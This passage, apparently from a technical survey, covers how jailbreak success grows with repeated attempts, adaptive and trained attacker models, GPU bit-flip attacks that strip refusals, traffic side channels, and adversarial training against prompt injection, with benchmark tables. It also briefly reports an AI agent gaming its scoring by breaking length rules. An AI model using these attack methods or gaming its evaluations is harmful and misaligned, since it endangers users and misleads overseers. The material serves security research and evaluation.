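Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two figures for Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts cut the left-hand side nearly in half. The curve through those two points gives a success rate of 62% at 1,000 attempts. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Their forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

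Over 500 attempts on three models, the random changes produced between 3.5 and 22 times the success rate of repeating the plain request. But when the team sent a successful input again, it worked only about 20% of the time. Many of the successes were due to chance, so an attacker couldn't pass them on to others as reliable jailbreaks.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the power law in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. In their data, each individual request follows the simple formula, with the chance of continued failure shrinking exponentially as attempts increase. They then proved that the average follows a power law only if there are enough very hard requests. Specifically, the density of requests with success probability p must be proportional to p^(b − 1) when p is close to zero. With b = 0.28, requests with p below 0.0001 would be about half as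 common as requests with p below 0.001, so however many attempts the attacker makes, a sizeable group of requests is still unlikely to have succeeded.

This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original data, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. Attacks succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

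### Later tests of the curve

An evaluator can seldom make thousands of attempts at every request, so it would help to forecast the result from a hundred. Estimating p for each request and putting it into the formula doesn't work for hard requests. When p = 0.001, all 100 attempts fail about nine times out of ten, and the evaluator then estimates p as zero and predicts that the attack will never succeed.

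Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fitted one distribution of p to all the requests together, which leaves room for values that are small but not zero. Their forecast for N attempts, based on n attempts already made, is

success(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − success(n)] × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted distribution and plays the role of b in the power law. For example, if 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

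Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the new method forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts using data from only 100. Its forecasts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. In one case, an attack that randomly changed the text of requests to GPT-4.1 mini reached a success rate of 92.6%. The new method had predicted 89.4%, and the obvious method 77.2%.

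The ranking of attacks also depended on the number of attempts. With one attempt per request, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes beat random text changes on GPT-4.1 mini. By 15 attempts, the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the curve is not a power law. In tests on small open models, the exponent grew with the number of attempts, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. Biroli's alternative assumes that extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires. Biroli fitted it to 100 random variations of each request, with 300 replies to each variation. On two Qwen models, it then predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations, with one reply to each, to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng's method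 was accurate to within factors of 1.7 and 2.0.

Some researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to much faster, exponential growth. Biroli attributes this to small test sets. Once an attack has succeeded on nearly every request, the average depends on the hardest one left, which follows the simple formula.

Most of Biroli's experiments added noise to the numbers that enter the network, which an API customer can't do, and none of the models had more than 9 billion parameters. However, a check with random character changes gave curves of the same form. The two forecasts also differ little in practice when the number of attempts is modest. On the smaller Qwen model, they were equally good up to about 300 attempts, and by then fewer than one request in 1,000 had failed on every attempt, according to the more lenient judge. But if Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a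 few attempts will underestimate what a persistent attacker can achieve, as Hughes's forecasts tended to do.

### Attackers that learn

In Best-of-N, every attempt at a given request has the same chance of success. An attacker can raise that chance by adapting to the target's replies or by training in advance.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how success grows with repeated attempts. A language model attacked AI agents in 21 scenarios and revised its approach after each reply, while the target remembered nothing from earlier rounds. The attacker needed only the target's replies. It succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on its first turn and in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds.

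Some of that rise may come from repeated attempts rather than learning. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time, in the middle of the observed range. That figure would be lower if the scenarios varied in difficulty, and an attacker may also use its first turn just to probe. Repeating the opening attack 15 times without feedback would show how much the revisions contributed.

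In the benchmark, three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with one attacker can miss more than half of the exploitable weaknesses.

Training an attacker in advance seems to matter most against targets that resist random variation. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short adversarial texts. The training signal was a judge's scores for the target's replies, so this method too requires only text replies. With 512 attempts at each of 40 requests it had not trained on, the attacker succeeded on 80% of them against an ordinary Llama 3 8B, and Best-of-N on 72%. Against a version of the model with extra training to resist attacks, the attacker succeeded on 72% and Best-of-N on 12%.

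The team also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind a content filter, through its API. With 128 attempts per request, an attacker trained on the target itself reached a success rate of 85.0%, and one trained on an open Qwen model reached 92.5%. Two earlier attacks reached 22.5% and 27.5%. The Qwen result is more worrying for a provider because the provider couldn't see any of the training. Attackers trained on one model did worse on another that was much more or much less robust, so training on a substitute model won't work for every pair of models.

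*RL-ATTACK*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also trains an attacker by trial and error, but it needs the target's confidence scores as well as its answers. Its targets were mostly small classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another. Within 20 queries per example, it reduced their accuracy to about 2%. For attacks on chat models, the team saved money by training the attacker on an open guard model before testing it on the chat models. It did better than a well-known method of iterative rewriting in four of six settings and used fewer queries in all six. Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, since some tests used the same guard model to determine whether an attack had succeeded.

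*Claudini* (2026) automated a different step, the invention of attack algorithms. The researchers gave AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, more than 30 published methods and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote, tested and revised algorithms on their own. Against an open OpenAI model that screens content, their best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 new requests, compared with 47.5% for the best existing one. An algorithm they had developed on other models and a different task succeeded 100% of the time against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for existing methods that the researchers had tuned automatically.

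All of these algorithms are white-box, since they need gradients from the model under attack. An attacker with only API access would have to run them on a surrogate model and depend on the attack transferring to the target. The agents mostly recombined known ideas, and they did much worse when they started with only the original Greedy Coordinate Gradient instead of the whole collection. In one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the score, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. The results still matter for evaluation, because a defence that survived every published attack when its developers tested it may fail against recombinations that an agent can now produce without human help.

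### Budgets and prices in evaluation

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons in November 2026, it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. A rate of 1.4% per attempt can lead to very different rates over many attempts. If all the successes came from a few requests that always work, 100 attempts at each request would still succeed on only 1.4% of them. If all the requests were equally hard and the attempts were independent, 76% of the requests would succeed at least once.

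Some developers publish results by number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Prompt injections against the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every attempt in every case had a 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so some cases must have been much harder than others. Additional safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

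The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort, because one attack may send a short text while another runs a large model between tries. Cost in dollars accounts for that difference. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, ranked models by what it would cost to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A dollar figure is easier to compare with what an attacker might be willing to spend, but it goes out of date as soon as someone finds a better method. When Hughes and colleagues combined their technique with a second published one, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274.

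Evaluators should therefore report success at several budgets, with the cost of each. In the example with two kinds of request, at one cent per attempt, the result would be 32% for up to $1 per request and 82% for up to $100. The cost should include failed attempts, judging, and any training of the attacker, and the report should state how many queries went to the target. A figure like RL-ATTACK's 20 queries leaves out the training, which is reasonable if the trained attacker will be used many times, but the report should disclose the omission. It should also state for how many requests every attempt failed.

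Larger budgets also require more accurate judges, because false positives accumulate as successes do. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, after 1,000 attempts at each request it will report success on 63% of requests even if the model never gave harmful help. Biroli had people check samples of the replies that two automated judges had flagged for one model. Only 14% of the first judge's sampled positives were harmful, compared with 79% of the second's. Limbach and colleagues found that judges could overstate success by up to 213%, which would turn a true rate of 30% into 94%. Their attack still did much better than the alternatives after they corrected for this, though the correction relied on one person's labels.

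### Where growth has slowed or stopped

Under Biroli's stricter scoring, up to 43 of 400 requests remained unbroken after 10,000 attempts, even on small open models. These requests may still be breakable. If each attempt has a 0.02% chance of success, a request can survive 10,000 attempts, and another 10,000 would then have an 86% chance of breaking it. By the same reasoning, 200 failures in a row against Claude Opus 4.6 are compatible with a success rate of about 1% per attempt.

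Providers can also stop an attack early. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach's team during preliminary experiments, even though the team had a research grant for this kind of testing. If a provider closes an account after 50 attempts, an attacker with p = 0.001 who can't open another account has a 5% chance of success, compared with 63% for 1,000 attempts.

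## What would an attacker gain by sharing the provider's hardware?

Language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and some cloud companies let several customers take turns on one GPU while each customer's data stays in its memory. If the barriers between customers fail, an attacker running a program on the same GPU as a model may be able to corrupt the model's stored weights or learn what other programs are doing from the caches and memory they share. A remote customer can only send text to the model and read its replies.

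This only works where outsiders can run code on the provider's GPUs. If a company runs only its own software on its machines, an attacker would have to break in first.

### Why a single bit can matter

Computer memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. If a program accesses one row rapidly enough, charge can leak from cells in neighbouring rows and change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Researchers have known of this fault, called Rowhammer, since 2014. The attacker never writes to the victim's memory, so rules against writing there don't prevent the attack.

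Most flipped bits do little harm. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weight of −0.1094, which a 16-bit format stores as −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. Flipping a bit in the fraction might change it to −1.875 × 2⁻⁴, or about −0.117. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to −1.75 × 2¹², or −7,168, which can swamp every other weight in the same calculation.

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that randomly flipping three in every 10,000 bits of a small model's weights made the model break down in only 26 of 500 trials. Deliberately chosen flips are far more destructive. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack that took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 67.3% accuracy to zero with three flips, and *SBFA* (2025) presents one that needs a single flip. An attacker normally has to know the model's weights to choose bits this well.

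### Demonstrations on real GPUs

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such faults on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, which workstations and some cloud services use. They found only eight bits that would flip in the part of the memory they tested, but one flip was enough to cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, though eight attempts were usually enough to do nearly as much damage. Flips in the fraction bits of a weight had almost no effect.

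Error-correcting memory (ECC) stops this attack. It stores extra bits that let the card repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. On the A6000 it slows machine learning by 3% to 10% and takes up about 6.5% of the memory, so operators often leave it off. Giving each customer a separate memory partition or a whole GPU also protects the victim's weights.

Coalson and colleagues used the same kind of fault to remove refusals instead of wrecking the model. In simulations on ten open models, 5 to 25 chosen bit flips raised the attack success rate to between 80% and 98%. On a real A6000 GPU, the rate was 69% to 91% for five models, and accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 3.3 points on average. After the attack, harmful requests from any user needed no special wording until the operator reloaded the model.

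Harmful requests still activated the refusal direction in the altered models almost as strongly as before, unlike in models attacked with an adversarial suffix. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the bit flips strengthen the tendency to answer and leave the signal to refuse in place. A defence that kept every weight within its original range cut the attack's average success rate from 87.2% to 9.6%, but the rate rose back to 70.2% when the attacker chose flips that stayed within that range.

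Someone who only wants harmful answers gains little from this attack. With the weights, they could run the model on their own computer and erase the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did. The attack makes more sense for someone who wants to alter a service that other people use.

Flipping bits is also harder on a closed model, because the attacker doesn't know which ones to flip. Flips chosen on a related model succeeded 70.4% of the time when the two models differed only in their last stage of training, 49.1% in a pair that shared an architecture and pretraining, and less than 20% for more distant pairs. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found that flips chosen on a language model also reduced the accuracy of vision-language models built on it by at least half. A provider that adapts a public model is therefore probably more vulnerable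 than one that trains its own from scratch.

### From corrupted weights to control of the machine

Two attacks from 2026 compromised more than the model. One, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), corrupted the tables that record which part of the GPU's memory belongs to which program. The attacker's program could then read all of that memory, including another program's cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. It also gained full control of the host computer. The attack required ECC to be off, but two cloud companies that the team checked rented out vulnerable cards with ECC off by default.

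The other, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), got past ECC by producing many more faults. With ECC off, the A6000 had about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. At that density, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same small block, which is more than ECC can repair. With ECC on, the card crashed about once an hour, and the researchers again took control of the host after four days of preparation.

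| Attack | Conditions on the RTX A6000 | Effect | Does ECC stop it? | Does separating customers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Shared card, ECC off | Ruins a model's accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| PrisonBreak | Shared card, ECC off, weights normally known | Removes most refusals | Probably, since it relies on similar faults | Probably, for the same reason |
| GPUBreach | Any program on the card, ECC off | Reads all GPU memory, controls the host | Yes | Not by itself, since the host is at risk even on an unshared card |
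| GPUThor | Any program on the card, ECC on | Crashes the card, controls the host | No | Not by itself, for the same reason |

The team could test GPUThor with ECC enabled only on the A6000. Three similar cards also had bit flips with ECC disabled, but the team found none on the cards they tested with newer GDDR6 memory, GDDR6X or high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The HBM result matters most for large models because server GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use HBM. It is only moderately reassuring, though, because the number of flips the same group found on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in roughly a year.

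NVIDIA had recommended ECC as the main defence. In August 2026 it advised operators to combine ECC with an IOMMU, which restricts which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres. It also advised them to watch for memory errors and review how they share GPUs. The IOMMU would have blocked the GPUThor takeovers that relied on double flips, but not the one that relied on a rarer triple flip. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the researchers advise against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other and say that a complete fix requires new hardware.

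An attacker can also learn about other programs on the same hardware without corrupting anything. When two programs share a cache, the victim's activity can push out the attacker's data, and the resulting delays give the attacker clues about what the victim was doing. In their review of earlier work, Lin and colleagues report that such observations on GPUs have exposed displayed images and model parameters, and that data left behind in GPU memory has exposed models' outputs.

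### What leaks over the network

Some timing leaks don't require access to the machine. *Mirage* (2026) describes two delays that a remote customer can observe when a service streams its replies. The wait for the first token depends mostly on the queue and on processing the prompt, while the gaps between later tokens depend mostly on generating the reply.

Prompt caching lets a service reuse earlier calculations when a new prompt begins with the same text as a previous one, so the reply starts sooner. If all customers share the cache, a fast reply to an attacker's prompt suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

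*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt, then another sent a prompt with the same beginning and timed the reply. The team found caching at eight providers and caches shared among all customers at seven. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into numerical representations, not for the chat model they tested. After the team reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations.

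An attacker could use this leak mostly to confirm that someone had sent a long text the attacker already knew. The test prompts were 5,000 tokens long and shared at least 95% of their text, and detection fell to chance as the prompts or the shared beginnings became short. Gu and colleagues couldn't recover unknown prompts token by token, partly because each guess entered the cache and spoiled later measurements. Giving every customer a separate cache removes the leak and should keep most of the savings, since strangers seldom send prompts with the same long beginning.

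A different attacker, such as an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network, can watch a user's encrypted traffic and learn from the packet sizes. Encryption hides the text but not its length. If a service streams "ripe yellow pear" one word at a time, the middle packet is two characters longer than the others.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 other questions, using only packet sizes and timing. On 17 of 28 commercial models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of target conversations it finds. They also projected results for a case where only about one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic. For 17 models, the observer would catch at least 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no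 false alarms.

That projection is sensitive to small changes in the false alarm rate. If the observer catches 20% of the targets, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce five false alarms for every correct one. An experiment with 11,716 background questions can't reliably distinguish that rate from zero. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the research, also warns that the amount and variety of the data limit these estimates.

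OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or didn't respond. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each streamed piece. On one model that Microsoft hosts, this lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, yet Microsoft considers the remaining risk impractical to exploit. A small drop in score can matter a lot when the topic is rare. Before the fixes, another data set from the same model gave a score of 93.4%, and 2.3% of alarms were projected to be correct when the observer caught a tenth of the targets. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

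Later work suggests that traffic reveals more than one topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models was answering, and with 76.7% accuracy which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent. They ran the models on their own server, and the classifier was given all the possible answers in advance, so accuracy on a busy commercial service could be much lower.

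These leaks mostly expose other users' data and don't steer the model. Unlike logprobs or a reported training loss, they can't guide a search for adversarial inputs. They might help indirectly, since an attacker who can tell which model a service runs can choose a better surrogate.

### Which goals require the machine?

| Goal | Remote customer | Program on the same machine |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reply to one request | Yes, with a jailbreak or a planted injection | Possible, but far more work |
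| Change replies for everyone | No, because inputs leave the weights unchanged | Yes, for the corrupted copy until it is reloaded |
| Learn secrets | Some, such as a system prompt or whether someone sent a known text | Potentially anything in memory, including weights and keys |
| Stop the service | Can slow it with costly requests | Can crash the card or corrupt the model |

Someone who wants a single forbidden answer has little reason to attack the hardware, because the methods in earlier sections are easier and don't require access to a particular GPU. A planted injection can also affect many users, but only those whose model reads it.

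To change the model for everyone, an attacker needs access to the machine or some other way to alter the weights. Even then, a large service runs many copies of a model, and faults in one card's memory affect only the users whose requests go to that copy. Stealing the weights directly from memory also requires access to the machine, and for a company whose main asset is a closed model, the theft could be a much greater loss than a jailbreak.

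A remote customer can make a model spend a long time on a request. The provider can limit the length of replies and the number of requests, but those limits don't prevent hardware faults. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) uses bit flips to make a model generate text endlessly. A GPUThor crash ends every job on the card, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. A crash alerts the operator, but when three flips fall in one block, ECC can "repair" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error, and the model keeps running with the wrong weight.

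## Can a model be trained to resist inputs designed against it?

A developer can make adversarial inputs stop working by changing the model's weights, which API customers can't do through their inputs. The main method is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains it to respond properly to them.

### The worst input the trainer can find

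Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss over many examples, each with an input x and a desired output y. Adversarial training first replaces each input with its worst version. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write the two objectives as

ordinary: min over θ of average [ loss(y given x) ]

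adversarial: min over θ of average [ max over t in T of loss(y given t(x)) ]

Here T is the set of changes an attacker can make to an input without changing the correct output. Since y is now the output the developer wants, the attacker tries to raise the loss rather than lower it.

Suppose a shop's chatbot should decline to reveal next week's price of pears. The loss for declining is 0.1 when a customer asks plainly, 0.3 in French and 4.0 in rhyme. A loss of 4.0 means the chatbot declines less than 2% of the time. Ordinary training on plain questions has almost nothing left to correct, because their loss is already low. Adversarial training finds the rhymed question, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it and then searches again, because the adjustment may have made the chatbot reveal the price in response to some other wording.

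The method works moderately well on images, where researchers can state T exactly. Zaremba and colleagues cite an image classifier trained on about 5 billion examples. It classified 83.9% of ordinary images correctly, and 71% when an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255.

For text, nobody can list all the rewordings that leave a harmful request harmful. Searching for adversarial inputs also takes a lot of compute. Greedy Coordinate Gradient tests about 256,000 suffixes to produce one, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). A trainer would have to repeat that search for every example, and again whenever the weights changed much.

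*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes a cheaper version. It alters the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens inside the model, where a gradient search is fast. The loss has a part for attacked prompts and a part for ordinary ones:

−[ log P(harmless reply | worst prompt) + log(1 − P(harmful reply | worst prompt)) ] − log P(good reply | ordinary prompt)

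Without the last term, the model could do well by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues reported in earlier work that resistance gained this way can carry over to attacks in real text. But a small shift in a prompt's numbers poorly approximates a completely different prompt, so this search also covers only part of what an attacker can do.

The worst loss that a search finds can be lower than the true maximum, but never higher. If the trainer in the pear example never tries rhyme, the worst loss found is 0.3. Training may then reduce that to 0.05, and the developer will report that the chatbot is robust even though it still reveals the price when asked in rhyme. The effectiveness of adversarial training therefore depends on how the trainer's search compares with the attacker's, and the attacker can search later, for longer and with knowledge of the defence.

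### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, attacked twelve published defences, searching harder for successful attacks and tuning their methods to each defence. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The paper is in the 2026 programme of USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

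Some of the defences in the table change the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some add a separate detector, and the last two run a hidden test that an injected instruction should disturb.

| Defence | Type | Attack success (%) | What guided the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 99 | Replies |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 95 | Replies |
| RPO | Prompt | 98 | Probabilities |
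| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100 | Probabilities |
| StruQ | Training | 100 | Probabilities |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96 | Replies |
| Protect AI | Detector | 90 | Replies, detector's scores |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 94 | Replies, detector's scores |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71 | Replies, detector's scores |
| Model Armor | Detector | 90 | Replies, detector's scores |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Over 80 | Probabilities |
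| MELON | Hidden test | 95 | Replies |

The rates aren't a ranking of the defences, because the team didn't test them all on the same benchmarks and models. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as with no defence.

For eight of the defences, the attack was a search in which one model proposed injections and another graded the results from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario but rarely needed that many. Among successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 queries with no defence and 14 with spotlighting, which marks off the text the model should trust. With the detectors, the median was between 21 and 46.

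An attacker with only API access could run most of these searches, because they used the agent's replies and actions, and someone who wants a detector's scores can often download the detector. The other four results are harder to reproduce through an API. For those, the team trained an attacker model with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case, and rewarded it according to the probability of a chosen output. Many newer services no longer return such probabilities. Limbach and colleagues trained a similar attacker on text replies alone, so a version for API customers seems feasible, but these four experiments don't demonstrate one.

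The experiment also differs from a real prompt injection in that the search optimized each injection on the same scenario used to score it. An attacker who plants text in an email has to test it on a copy of the victim's situation, and the results of the 800 queries are weak evidence of how often the finished text would work in the real one.

The choice of model often mattered more than the defence. GPT-5 Mini resisted all of the benchmark's ready-made injections even without a defence, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence. An evaluator who used only the ready-made attacks would have concluded that the undefended model was safe.

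The three training-based defences learned from attacks that their developers had collected or generated. Nasr and colleagues' attacker often beat them by imitating text from the system prompt, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify roles largely by style. Nasr's team compares these failures to earlier ones with images, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Only searching for new attacks during training gave real protection there, and only against the kind of change that the search covered.

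People did better than the automated search. In a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios also used to test the search, which succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the participants, since hundreds of them could try each scenario, but even the best single participant succeeded in 75%.

### Google's training of Gemini

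Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked academic defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports what Google DeepMind achieved by training a commercial model. In the tests, a user mentions private information to Gemini, such as a passport number, and later asks it to summarize an email or a calendar event. The email or event contains an injected instruction to send that information to the attacker.

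Each injection was tested on 500 conversations that the attacker had never seen, which is closer to what an outside attacker faces than Nasr's test. Even so, in every scenario at least one of three automated attacks produced an injection that worked on more than 70% of the conversations with an undefended Gemini 2.0. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to make.

The team then added eight defences outside the model, such as warnings in the prompt and filters, and ran each attack with and without tuning it to the defence. The tuned attack did at least as well as the untuned one in 16 of 24 combinations. In the other eight, the untuned attack, developed on the undefended model, did better, and Shi and colleagues suspect the defence had given the search confusing feedback. A defence can therefore look strong against an adaptive attack and still fail against one transferred from another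 model, so evaluators need to try both.

For Gemini 2.5, the developers trained the model itself. They generated thousands of injections that had worked, paired them with replies in which the model carried on with the user's task, and trained on these pairs. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying a model reply. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar. The success rates for stealing a passport number, in per cent, were:

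| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Rewriting guided by replies | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email | Rewriting guided by probabilities | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email | Random tokens guided by probabilities | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar | Rewriting guided by replies | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar | Rewriting guided by probabilities | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar | Random tokens guided by probabilities | 98.6 | 0 |

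After the training, the attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. But the attack that needs the least access, guided only by the model's replies, remained the strongest and took no more queries than before. The training nearly eliminated attacks that use random tokens, which are already difficult for API customers when a service withholds probabilities, but it was much less effective against attacks that use plausible sentences.

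The comparison may understate or overstate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 also differed from 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability to follow instructions made it easier to attack with natural language. But the test used the same three attack methods that had supplied the training data, so a new method might succeed more often than the table suggests.

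An ordinary test, which replays old attacks, would have hidden most of Gemini 2.5's remaining weakness. The success rate of 1,799 prompts with injections optimized against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5, but new attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded up to 94.6% of the time.

The training didn't noticeably harm the model's general performance, which removes one common objection to adversarial training. It worked better when combined with a warning in the prompt, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. With the warning, the strongest calendar attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Most of that protection came from the warning, but users sometimes want an assistant to pass on private details, and the warning can get in the way. It is also specific to the theft of private information and might do little against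 an injection with another aim.

### More time to reason

A model that reasons before it answers might detect an attack unlike any it was trained on. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by letting two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained injected commands. In most of the settings they tested, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

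These tasks have clear rules, but the rules on harmful requests can be ambiguous, and reasoning for longer doesn't resolve the ambiguity. More reasoning hardly reduced the success of an attacker that kept rephrasing requests for harmful help, because the attacker could find versions whose answers didn't clearly break the rules.

OpenAI also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the middle three. Doubling an attacker's work is useful, but the gain is modest compared with the artificial tasks, where attack success fell towards zero.

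*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When one model's reasoning limit was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, it ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. Another model refused around 70% of harmful requests whatever the limit. The attacks were all ready-made, so the experiment doesn't show how well reasoning protects a model when an attacker searches for inputs that work against it.

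Longer reasoning can increase the risk if the attacker can read it, because each extra token is another chance for the model to reveal something it shouldn't. In one model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of injected content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose. The harm depends on the attacker's goal. A password in the visible reasoning is a leak, but an injected command that the model discusses and doesn't carry out may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning helps protect the password, but it doesn't stop an agent from acting on an injected command if it can call tools while still reasoning.

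Images were another exception in OpenAI's tests. Pictures designed to fool a different model fooled a version of o1 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% with the most. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that reasoning helps only when the model can still make sense of the attacked input. They tested a gradient-based attack on three related vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. An instruction to ignore text in the image gave no protection to the model without adversarial training, but it greatly raised the loss of the attacker's target output in the model with the most adversarial training.

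The team then adversarially trained only the image-processing part of a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model that had gained little from longer reasoning. After this training, longer reasoning helped considerably. Reasoning therefore seems to supplement adversarial training more than replace it, at least for images.

### Figures for models released in 2026

Recent models resist prompt injection much better than those of 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100 for a model released in November 2025. Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, gives these rates on a newer benchmark, in per cent:

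| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9 |

The two benchmarks used different attacks, so it is hard to say precisely how much models have improved since Opus 4.5. The newer benchmark also reuses attacks from a contest held early in the year, and tests of Gemini 2.5 showed that old attacks can make a model look more robust than it is.

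Anthropic therefore also reports tests with attackers that adapt. The next table gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded against the model with reasoning switched on and no additional safeguards.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
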